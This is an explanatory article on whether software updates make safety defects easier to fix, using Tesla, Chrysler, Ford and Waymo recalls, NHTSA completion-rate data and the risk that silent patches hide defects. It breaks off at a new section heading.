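# Software updates as a remedy for safety defects, and their use to hide them

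## Safety defects, software updates and recalls

Cars, airliners, pacemakers and radiotherapy machines all depend on software, which their makers can change after the sale, often wirelessly. Engineers call such machines safety-critical systems because their failure can injure or kill people. When one of them has a dangerous flaw, the remedy is often a software update, and many people believe that a flaw in software is easier to fix than a flaw in a metal part. There is considerable truth in this belief, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Updates also allow a maker to correct a flaw without disclosing that it existed.

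Two recalls that Tesla, the American carmaker, decided on in April 2026 are useful to compare. One covered 173 Cybertruck pickups with 18-inch steel wheels. Rough roads and hard cornering can strain the holes in the brake rotor that hold the wheel studs until cracks form, and a stud may eventually separate from the hub, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V255* (2026), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A driver had reported pulsing brakes in October 2025. Tesla decided on the recall on 14 April and planned to write to owners on 20 June. Under Tesla's workshop instructions, *Replace Hubs, Rotors, and Lug Nuts* (2026), a technician lifts the truck, replaces four hubs, four rotors and 24 lug nuts, and then takes it to an empty stretch of car park for a torque test. The job takes 2.1 hours, and Tesla's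 mobile technicians cannot do it.

The other recall concerned the rear-view cameras of 218,868 cars. A software release could keep the camera's picture off the screen for up to 11 seconds after the car woke, according to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), so a driver who reversed immediately had to rely on the mirrors and looking over the shoulder. Tesla's engineers learned of the delay on 10 April, halted the release that day and began sending out a corrected version on 11 April. Tesla said in the first version of the report, filed on 4 May, that more than 99.92 per cent of the cars had installed the correction, which leaves at most about 175 cars, roughly as many as the whole Cybertruck recall. If every car had needed 2.1 hours in a workshop, the repairs would have taken about 460,000 hours of labour. For the owners it was "an easy fix", as TFLcar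 put it in the headline of *Tesla Recalls Nearly 219,000 Cars for Delayed Rearview Camera Images* (2026).

A patch is a change made to software already in use to correct a flaw. An over-the-air (OTA) update is any software change delivered wirelessly. A safety defect is a flaw, in hardware or software, that creates an unreasonable risk of harm. The idea of unreasonable risk comes from *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) confirmed that design errors count as defects and that software, including later updates, is vehicle equipment. The agency added that when the root cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even if no car has yet failed.

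A recall is the legal process that follows. The maker must notify the regulator, the owners and the dealers and remedy the problem free of charge, and NHTSA monitors the work. The remedy may be a repair, a replacement or a software change, so a "recalled" car need not go anywhere. (Strictly, the camera recall rested on a breach of the federal standard for rear visibility, which American law treats as a separate ground from a defect. The blank screen is as much of a hazard on either ground.)

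The completion rate is the share of recalled products that have received the remedy, and it varies widely between recalls. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that by late April 2026, 99.2 per cent of 1.85 million Teslas had received an update to fix a possible failure to detect an unlatched hood. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170* (2026) shows a rate of 46 per cent for a recall that began a year later, over a trim panel that can come off on the road.

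### How hardware and software fail

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures into two classes. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing how people design, make, operate or document the product. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, told an engineers' mailing list that he thought the definition of random failure was incomplete, giving the example of stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory. The boundary is therefore slightly unclear, but most of what follows relies on the distinction. "Design fault" is a plain name for the usual cause of a systematic failure.

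Hardware can fail because of wear or because of its design. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an article by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the example of a 3-volt capacitor used in a circuit that needed a 5-volt one. Every unit built to that design has the weakness, even when its parts are new. Wear and design both played a part in the cracking of the Cybertruck's rotors. The cracks grow with use and strain, but Tesla's analysis before production had found that the shape of the hub mounting contributed to cracking in tests. Tesla had meant to fit an improved rotor from the start of production, but left it out through what it called a "change management error". In its filing with NHTSA, the company estimated that 5 per cent of the recalled trucks, about nine, had the defect.

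The corresponding estimate for the camera software was 100 per cent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, observed in its 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, that software does not wear out. Manufacturing also adds little variation, because making another unit means copying a file, and anyone can check that the copy matches the original. Almost every software fault is therefore an error of design or development, and every copy of the program has it.

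Copies of a program that share a defect need not all fail at once. A program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time, but the inputs may arrive at random, as the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, so engineers can treat software failures statistically. Tesla drivers saw the blank screen only if they shifted into reverse within seconds of waking the car. By 1 May, Tesla had counted 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault among 218,868 cars, about one for every 7,500, and knew of no collision. A low count of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a program is sound. The FDA made a similar point about branching, a program's ability to follow different paths for different inputs. It said that a fault on a path users seldom take can stay hidden until long after the product goes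 on sale.

Worn metal parts also tend to show signs before they fail. A driver can hear and feel a cracking rotor from inside the Cybertruck's cabin, whereas the only warning Tesla listed for the camera fault was the blank image, which is the failure itself. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) drew this contrast in general terms and also described a case that involved both kinds of failure. In August 2005 the instruments of a Boeing 777 out of Perth indicated that it was flying too fast and, at the same time, close to a stall. An accelerometer had failed. The unit that used its readings had recorded the failure, but because of a software flaw it did not check the accelerometer's status again after a restart. The automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet before the pilot regained control and returned to land. Replacing the accelerometer would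 have repaired that aircraft but left the software flaw in place.

Because every unit runs a copy of the same software, one update can fix a defect in all of them or give all of them a new one. An implanted device that breaks down harms one patient, but a flaw in its software can cause failures in every patient with the same device. Between 1990 and 2000, software problems led to the recall of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41 per cent of all those recalled, according to the National Research Council. With the Tesla cameras, one update introduced a fault and another corrected it within a fortnight. The cars did not have the fault when they left the factory, because the newest dated from January 2024 and the faulty update went out between 2 and 9 April 2026, as TFLcar reported.

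### Six premises

Spelled out, the belief that software defects are easier to fix comes to this:

1. Reach: the update gets to nearly every unit, and soon.
2. Effectiveness: once installed, it removes the hazard.
3. No new harm: it does not bring in a hazard of its own.
4. A curable cause: the trouble lies in something that a change of software can put right.
5. A willing maker: the manufacturer decides to write the update and send it.
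6. An honest record: the maker truthfully reports both the defect and the change.

Wireless delivery directly affects reach, meaning how many of the affected cars receive the remedy, and little else. If the premise about reach is true, it is enough to show that software is easier to install than a new brake rotor. "Easier to fix" is a much stronger claim and requires the first five premises together. Suppose 1,000 cars have the same fault. An update that reaches 990 of them but works in only half makes 495 safe, while a workshop repair that reaches 700 and always works makes 700 safe. Completion rates are supposed to indicate how many cars have been made safe, but here the update has the much higher rate and makes fewer cars safe.

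A software fix protects a system only once someone has installed it. In September 2004 a countdown timer in the software of an air traffic control centre at Palmdale, California, reached zero and shut the system down, leaving controllers unable to speak to aircraft over a large part of the south-west. The Federal Aviation Administration knew of the bug and was already distributing a patch, but the centre was not yet running it. In the meantime the agency had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, and they had not done so. A backup failed within a minute of starting. The National Research Council, which recounts the episode, cites press reports that aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times.

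An update meant to improve software can introduce a new fault, which engineers call a regression. They guard against regressions by revalidation, the testing and analysis needed to show that changed software is still safe. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that reliability engineering treats a changed program as a new item rather than a repaired one, so a long record of trouble-free running strictly belongs to the version that the update replaced. The FDA warned that because software can be changed quickly, people, including professionals, mistakenly believe that its problems are easy to correct. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also argued against this belief at length. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software, and in 192 of those (79 per cent) the defect was introduced by a change made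 after the software's first release. The proportion of all changes that introduced defects is unknown, because nobody counted the changes that did no harm.

An update could not remedy the defect in the rotor recall, because software cannot repair a crack in cast iron. It might conceivably limit the truck's speed, but that would be a mitigation, which lowers the risk from a defect without removing its cause. A low cost per car surely makes a manufacturer more likely to fix a defect, but someone still has to investigate the complaint, accept that it points to a fault and assign engineers to it, which took a day in the camera case.

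A good patch makes a car safer even if nobody records it, so "easier to fix" can be true without an honest record. But outsiders need that record to check the other five conditions. Without it, a regulator cannot tell whether an update was meant to remove a hazard, let alone whether it did.

### The opposing argument

A software update costs little, is delivered remotely and leaves no visible trace, so a manufacturer can also use one to fix a safety defect without admitting that it existed.

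Many people have to know about the Cybertruck repair. Suppliers make the new parts, technicians work from a written bulletin, and every owner has to bring the truck in and will want to know why. The old parts also remain as evidence. The cracked rotors from the October service visit went back to the suppliers, who spent months testing them. A software update needs no parts or appointment. It overwrites the faulty program on the car, and it can arrive with a dozen unrelated changes and a note about improvements.

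From 11 to 27 April, a remedy existed for the fault in Tesla's cameras, but there was no recall. Tesla spent most of that time working out how many cars the fault affected, and then reported it with a dated chronology, so nothing in the episode suggests concealment. However, if Tesla had decided against a recall, its customers would have had the same working cameras but would not have received a letter in July.

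A silent patch is a change that corrects a flaw without disclosing it. Concealment means knowingly keeping a defect from the regulators, owners or users who should be told. Many silent patches are innocent, because programmers correct small errors all the time and the law requires only some of them to be reported. A silent patch does fix the cars that receive it, but owners whose cars missed the update do not know that they are driving with a hazard. Someone who had an accident before the update may never learn that the flaw was partly the cause, and regulators cannot notice that a company keeps making the same mistake.

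Wireless updates can leave a far better record than workshop visits, as Tesla's ability to count its corrected cars to a hundredth of a per cent suggests. But the manufacturer holds that record, and outsiders see only what it files. The Center for Auto Safety's *NHTSA Enforcement Bulletin* (2016) raised this concern with the regulator, NHTSA. The American consumer group wanted stronger enforcement to stop manufacturers "evading their duty to report and recall" defects in software and complex electronics, which the government was poorly equipped to find for itself. Another commenter proposed requiring manufacturers to monitor their systems and report constantly, because some defects might show no outward sign. NHTSA replied that its guidance did not rule this out, but did not take the proposal further.

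## How many machines a fix reaches, and how fast

A recalled car with a faulty part gets repaired only if the owner hears about the recall, books an appointment and gives up the car for a few hours, and millions of owners never do. A wireless update requires far less effort from the owner, and the figures that manufacturers file with NHTSA largely support the claim that more cars get fixed this way. Tesla's two biggest wireless recalls reached about 98 per cent of the cars in roughly a year. But the usual comparison with workshop repairs exaggerates the advantage of updates, because it compares new cars with old ones. Most American recalls for faulty software also still require a visit to a dealer.

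### From the engineer to the car

A modern car contains many small computers called electronic control units. One runs the engine, another the brakes, others the windows and wipers, and a telematics unit connects the car to the outside world. An update passes through them roughly as follows.

1. Build: engineers correct the program and prepare a package for each model and type of control unit that has the fault.
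2. Sign: the manufacturer computes a digital signature from the package and a secret key. Any later change to the package makes the signature invalid.
3. Select: a server picks the cars that need the package, by identification number and current software version, often starting with a small batch.
4. Download: the telematics unit fetches the package, verifies the signature and passes the software to the right control unit.
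5. Install: the control unit writes the new version into spare memory beside the old one, which keeps running.
6. Check: the unit confirms that the new copy is complete and matches the hardware.
7. Switch over: once the car is parked, the unit restarts from the new copy.
8. Roll back: if the new copy does not start properly, the unit returns to the old one.

The manufacturer's server logs the result for each car, and these logs give the manufacturer its count of corrected cars.

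*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) compares this process with smartphone updates. If one app on a phone fails to update, the others keep working, but a car's control units depend on one another, so a failed update can leave the car undrivable. A later section describes cases where this happened. The units also differ greatly in memory, and an engine control unit may have very little. A unit without room for a second copy of its software must overwrite its only copy, which leaves it no working version to return to if the power fails during the update. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to exclude some units from wireless updates.

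The same channel also attracts attackers, the main concern of Halder and colleagues. An attacker could resend an old, genuine package with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid, so the car also has to check that the package is recent.

### When the owner has to come in

The fullest evidence on conventional recalls comes from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a study of 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks between 2010 and 2022, covering about 336 million vehicles. Wireless remedies were rare then. According to NHTSA's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025), recalls involving them covered about 7.5 million vehicles in 2020, 2021 and 2022 combined, so the study almost entirely reflects workshop repairs.

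NHTSA calculates the completion rate of a recall like this:

completion rate = 100 × vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

"Remedied" includes cars that a workshop inspected and found to need no repair. If a maker recalls 100,000 cars, 5,000 of them have been exported or scrapped, and workshops remedy 57,000, the rate is 57,000 out of 95,000, or 60 per cent. When NHTSA averages several recalls, it gives the larger ones more weight. Its example uses two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020, one of roughly 700 vehicles with a rate of 100 per cent and one of roughly 3,000 with a rate of 86 per cent. The weighted average is 89 per cent, whereas a simple average would be 93 per cent.

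By the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after a remedy became available, the major manufacturers had remedied 61 per cent of the recalled vehicles. The worst year was 2015, at 52 per cent, and the best was 2022, at 69 per cent. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a slightly higher average, 65.8 per cent, for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022.

Recall completion rates are lower when owners have to wait for a remedy. The rate was roughly 80 per cent when manufacturers told owners within 60 days that a remedy was ready, and roughly 50 per cent when they took a year. NHTSA suggests that owners who find no repair available become frustrated or lose interest. But delay may not explain the whole difference, because some of the slowest recalls also involved the oldest cars. In the enormous Takata airbag recalls, parts were scarce and some of the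 cars were 20 years old. Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of only 12.2 per cent in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2 per cent in its others.

Long waits for a final remedy also affect a larger share of vehicles than of recalls. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), 79 per cent of the vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53 per cent of the recalled vehicles.

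Recall completion rates fall sharply as cars get older, although the table summarising this in the 2025 study almost certainly contains a mistake. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the table gives a completion rate of 84.1 per cent where the oldest car was up to three years old, 34.2 per cent at four to nine years and 62.6 per cent at ten years or more. Someone has evidently swapped the last two rows, and the rate actually falls from 84 per cent to about 63 and then to about 34. The study's appendix lists the rates by model year. For recalls in 2018, the lowest rate for any model year in the four-to-nine range was 55.8 per cent, yet the table gives an average of 40.4 per cent for the whole range, which is impossible because an average cannot be lower than every number in it. The same error appears in each of the other four years.

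Owners of new cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer has their address. Older cars change hands, so the recall letter often goes to the wrong person. According to NHTSA, up to 30 per cent of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls have a new owner or address every year.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied why owners do or do not respond to recalls. Its report *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) lists five main factors: convenience, the owner's view of the danger, awareness of the recall, the supply of parts and the age of the car. A wireless update needs no parts and takes hardly any of the owner's time. It can also fix the car of an owner who has never heard of the recall or thinks it trivial. Age is the only serious obstacle left, since older cars may have no connection.

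All these rates come from the manufacturers' own counts. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has remedied or properly deducted as scrapped or exported. It also has no data on owners' incomes, how serious each defect is or what the repair would otherwise cost. The agency built a statistical model from the three factors it found most useful: the manufacturer, the age of the oldest car and the wait for a remedy. The model came within ten percentage points of the reported rate for only about 61 per cent of the recalls, so a good deal of the variation has other causes.

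### Measured rates for wireless recalls

In a Bloomberg Law article, Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, counted five wireless recalls in the United States in 2020 and 24 in 2024. The number of vehicles they covered rose from 337,592 to 6,769,773, which NHTSA later revised to 6,789,628. In 2025 the number fell to 4,404,887. One manufacturer can change these totals substantially. Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of the vehicles in 2024 but only 680,000 in 2025, when Ford had 2.4 million.

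The 24 recalls in 2024 that NHTSA counts as using wireless updates made up about 2.5 per cent of that year's vehicle recalls and 23 per cent of the recalled vehicles. Both shares are somewhat overstated, because NHTSA includes recalls in which wireless updates provide only part of the remedy, and some of the cars counted had to go to a dealer.

NHTSA officials told GAO that wireless recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have so little to do, but GAO's account gives no figure. Raviv wrote only that the rate was "likely" much higher than for traditional recalls. Both expectations are reasonable, and readers can check them against manufacturers' quarterly filings.

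In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, some more than ten years old, because the controls on its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to prevent misuse. The recall's size makes it a good test. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7 per cent of the cars had the update by the first quarterly report, for January to March 2024, leaving 209,254 without it. The rate passed 98 per cent in the fourth report, about a year after the recall began, and was 98.8 per cent after two years.

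In another recall, Tesla also used an online update to correct warning lights with lettering smaller than the law requires (Fortune, 2024). That recall followed nearly the same course, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V-051* (2025).

Other manufacturers have done less well. Chrysler recalled just over a million vehicles in 2024 because radio software could stop the rear-view image from displaying. Under *Recall 24V436000*, owners could get the fix wirelessly or from a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V436* (2026) shows the completion rate, by the agency's formula, rising from about 71 per cent in the first report to 91 per cent in the seventh. Ford offered the same choice in *Recall 24V801000*, for a different camera fault, and had fixed 274 of 391 vehicles by the third report in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V801* (2025).

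| Recall | Vehicles | Delivery | First report | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | Wireless | 89.7% | 98.8% (eighth) |
| Tesla, warning lights | 2,193,869 | Wireless | 87.1% | 98.1% (fourth) |
| Chrysler, camera picture | 1,033,433 | Wireless or dealer | 71% | 91% (seventh) |
| Ford, camera picture | 391 | Wireless or dealer | 24% | 70% (third) |

Chrysler and Ford do not say in these filings how many cars received the update by each route, so the lower figures could reflect poor connections, reluctant owners or cars that only a dealer could update. Neither recall came close to 100 per cent, even though a wireless remedy was available.

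The age of the cars explains part of the 37-point gap between Tesla's 98 per cent and the 61 per cent in NHTSA's study. Cars that can receive wireless updates are mostly young, and owners of young cars bring them in for repair more often anyway. NHTSA found a rate of 84 per cent for cars up to three years old, which reduces Tesla's advantage to about 14 points.

Comparing recalls by one company removes some other differences. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* lists completion rates after eight quarters for recalls that reached that point in 2025. Five Tesla recalls with software remedies had reached between 96.5 and 99.7 per cent. A recall of 15,869 Teslas whose seat belts might come loose from an anchor, which a technician had to fix by hand, had reached 87.4 per cent, and another recall requiring a physical repair had reached 74.3 per cent. NHTSA warns against comparing rates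 across recalls because parts shortages delay some of them. That warning is fair when judging how hard a company tries, but this comparison should include the effect of shortages because avoiding them is one advantage of software.

The 99.92 per cent completion rate of Tesla's camera recall is a poor guide to how many cars other updates can reach. The fault had arrived in an update, so every affected car had a working connection and an owner who accepted updates. A defect present from the factory also affects cars that have been offline for months, as in the Autopilot recall.

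Tesla's percentages could also be slightly too low. In eight quarterly reports on the Autopilot recall, the company listed no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for two million cars built over more than a decade. Many of the 23,728 cars without the update may be wrecks, which Tesla could have deducted under NHTSA's formula. But NHTSA cannot verify the count of repaired cars, whether it comes from a server or a dealer. For its own monitoring, the agency classes any recall with a wireless remedy as high-risk, as it does recalls involving airbags and school buses.

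### What speed is worth

Completion rates don't measure what happens while owners wait for a fix. Suppose a million cars have a fault that causes one serious crash per 10 million vehicle-days, where a vehicle-day is one uncorrected car in use for one day. Without a remedy, there would be 45 crashes in 450 days.

Suppose that workshops repair the cars at an even pace and reach 61 per cent on day 450. On average over that period, 69.5 per cent of the cars are unrepaired, which gives about 313 million vehicle-days of exposure and 31 crashes. Suppose instead that an update reaches 98 per cent of the same cars at an even pace in 30 days and none after that. On average, 51 per cent of the cars are uncorrected during those 30 days, which gives 15.3 million vehicle-days. The remaining 2 per cent add 8.4 million over the next 420 days. The total is 23.7 million vehicle-days and about 2.4 crashes.

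| Remedy | Share corrected by day 450 | Serious crashes in 450 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 |
| Workshop, even pace | 61% | 31 |
| Workshop, even pace | 84% | 26 |
| Workshop, even pace | 98% | 23 |
| Update, 90% by day 90 and 98% by day 365 | 98% | 6.8 |
| Update, 98% by day 30 | 98% | 2.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from speed. If workshops could persuade 98 per cent of owners to come in, but still took 450 days, they would prevent only about eight more crashes than they do at 61 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent in the first month would prevent about 21 more. A regulator that looked only at the fifth quarterly report would see the same completion rate for the fast and slow recalls.

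The 30-day figure is optimistic for a large fleet with cars of all ages. The fifth row of the table uses the pace of the Autopilot recall and gives 6.8 crashes, nearly three times as many as the last row but less than a quarter of the 31 for workshop repairs. The 6.8 is probably too high, because it assumes that cars install the update at an even pace over the first 90 days, and many install it in the first week or two. The same assumption makes the workshop figure too high as well if the keenest owners come in first.

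The example also assumes that every car is equally likely to crash. Some of the cars an update misses are sitting unused in a garage or scrapyard, whereas a ten-year-old car whose owner ignores recall letters may be on the road every day. If so, the update's real advantage is larger than the table shows.

The example counts from the day the remedy is ready. Each day before that adds another tenth of a crash, whether the remedy is an update or a workshop repair. If the manufacturer took 295 days to write the update and the workshop repair was available at once, there would be 31 crashes in the 450 days with either remedy. Quick delivery therefore does little for drivers if the company spends most of a year deciding whether there is a defect.

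### Where delivery fails

A car needs a connection to download an update. Halder and colleagues point out that a phone is on and connected to a network nearly all the time, while a car may spend the working week in an underground car park with no signal. A long installation can also drain the battery. When American phone companies closed their 3G networks in 2022, cars whose modems could use nothing newer permanently lost their connection unless someone replaced the hardware.

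Owners can also delay a fix. Many manufacturers ask the driver to approve an update because the car can't be used while it installs. A driver who needs the car can postpone the update indefinitely, which leaves the defect unfixed, just as ignoring a recall letter would. GAO notes that federal law does not require owners to have recalled cars fixed.

Outside the car industry, wireless delivery is often unavailable. Hospitals keep many devices on isolated networks, or on none, so that attackers cannot reach them, and a technician has to find and update each device by hand. At 15 minutes each, 500 infusion pumps would take 125 hours, and the ward has to do without each pump during its update. Maintenance staff generally load safety-critical software into airliners on the ground, one aircraft at a time, as they did in the Airbus A320 campaign of November 2025. An owner who must obey the regulator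 can still update every aircraft in a small fleet quickly this way, but the work requires labour and keeps aircraft on the ground.

In cars, the most common obstacle is that the faulty program sits in a control unit that only a dealer can reprogram. The *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary* from AutoSoftToday, a website that tracks software recalls, lists 15 recalls, three of which offered a wireless remedy. Those three covered 221,115 of about 1.46 million recalled vehicles, and Tesla's camera recall accounted for nearly all of the 221,115. The site lists a dealer visit as the remedy for 423,062 Hyundais that might brake without warning, 419,035 Chryslers whose side airbags might not deploy properly and 144,049 Mercedes-Benzes whose instrument panels could go blank. According to the site, airbag and driver-assistance systems often need calibration or physical checks after reprogramming.

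The website's annual totals suggest that May was not unusual. It counted 186 software recalls in 2024, covering 14.9 million vehicles, and 203 in 2025, covering 12.6 million. Comparing these totals with NHTSA's figures suggests that about 13 per cent of software recalls in 2024 had a wireless remedy. Those recalls covered about 46 per cent of the vehicles, a share that fell to about 35 per cent in 2025. These are rough estimates, since the website decides for itself what counts as a software recall. Even so, a software recall clearly does not imply a wireless remedy, and owners of most cars with faulty software had to take them in for repair, as they would for faulty brakes.

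Software updates that dealers must install can spread very slowly. In May 2025 Ford recalled 12,219 Bronco sport utility vehicles because the rear-view picture could stay on the screen after the driver had finished reversing. Under the recall notice, *Rearview camera malfunction/fmvss 111*, dealers install new software free of charge. Ford began notifying owners in June. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V312* (2026) shows 169 vehicles remedied in the first report and 173 in both the second and the third, the last of these in January 2026. That is 1.4 per cent of the vehicles recalled. Ford gave no reason in the filing. Owners ignoring recalls is an unlikely explanation, because all of these Broncos had already been repaired under an earlier recall, though technicians had done the work incorrectly.

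## Whether the update removes the defect

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,067 driverless cars in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses. All the cars already had corrected software, so the recall was 100 per cent complete on the day Waymo filed it. Eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the cars received the new software.

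A completion rate counts installations, but an update's effectiveness depends on how the product behaves afterwards, which is often much harder to observe. An engineer can test the correction to Tesla's rear-view camera by waking the car, shifting into reverse and looking at the screen. A correction to how a driverless car responds to school buses is harder to test because traffic, angle and light vary with each encounter, so one success is weak evidence about the next.

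### The school bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while picking up or dropping off children. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and wait until the signals end. In a Waymo, the driver is an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of sensors and software that can send questions to remote human staff.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature of the system keeps the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, so an earlier update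 had introduced the fault.

The first case Waymo found dates from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded. NHTSA learned from a media report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date. According to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety operator on board came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus, then drove around its front and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo identified the behaviour that month and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

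The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo declined, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. The installation lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old version, which weakens the five incidents as evidence that the update failed. By early January the district knew of 20 incidents in the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

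A Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The oncoming bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's system then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, which lends some support to Waymo's view of human drivers, though a single stop is weak evidence.

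According to the NTSB's preliminary account, this car did what the update was supposed to make it do. It stopped, then set off again because a person gave it a wrong answer, not to get out of the bus's way. The update may therefore have completely removed the stated cause without stopping cars from passing school buses, and a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause.

From the start, NHTSA defined the problem by the hazard rather than by its cause. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December, the agency asked about any case of a car passing a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. It also counted equipment and services away from the vehicle as part of the system under investigation, which covers the remote assistants. Waymo's recall, filed a week later, covered one cause of the behaviour in one series of software releases.

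On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. In the opening document, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will judge the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not yet found that the fix failed, but if it does, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

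Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is accurate, the citations stopped, but apparently not until about four months after the November update. The reply is also weak evidence that the November update worked, because the improvements may have come in later releases.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

NHTSA's majority and Waymo's run without citations are both based on counts. Judging the fix requires knowing the proportion of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past, before and after the update. A count can rise while that proportion falls, or the reverse.

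The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025, about nine school weeks. About 36 more school weeks, allowing for holidays, passed before NHTSA opened its query. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, so the table uses hypothetical totals of ten incidents before the fix and 15 after it. The published reports also do not give the date of the last incident NHTSA counted, so the table shows two possibilities. In one, the count runs until the query opened. In the other, it ends on 20 January 2026, the deadline for Waymo's answers to NHTSA's letter.

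| Period | School weeks | Incidents (invented) | Incidents per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| After the fix, to 6 November 2026 | 36 | 15 | 0.4 |
| After the fix, to 20 January 2026 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |

In both cases, most of the incidents happened after the fix. The weekly rate of incidents has fallen by more than 60 per cent in one case and more than doubled in the other.

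The number of cars changed too. If nothing else changes, having more cars on the road when school buses are running leads to more encounters with them and more violations. The published fleet figures are hard to reconcile. NHTSA estimated 2,000 cars in October 2025. Waymo counted 3,067 in December, and 4,488 in its recalls of November 2026, which include a newer generation of the system. The query covers 2,895 cars, which St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, described as nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, but which is about 65 per cent of the 4,488.

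School holidays affect Waymo's claim in particular. Schools are closed for the summer for roughly a third of the time between the end of March and early November, so robotaxis have fewer chances to pass a school bus illegally.

Reporting effort varies as well. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras to record vehicles that ignored its stop arm. A district without cameras, or without staff to watch the footage, will report fewer violations for the same driving, and a district in a public dispute with Waymo will probably look harder. Citation counts also miss incidents for which no one issued a citation, such as the first case Waymo found. Even for Austin, the totals differ by source. In January the district knew of 20 incidents, but ten months later a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), gave 19,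 plus six in Atlanta. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the district.

Citations are better measured per encounter with a stopped school bus than per mile, although companies publish mileage. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the 12 citations came to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus, and the figure would improve if Waymo gave more rides at night. NHTSA asked in its December letter how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the answer.

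Cars with the update kept passing school buses, so the update did not remove the hazard. It may have made such events much rarer, but people outside Waymo and NHTSA cannot tell from the public evidence.

### Closed freeway lanes

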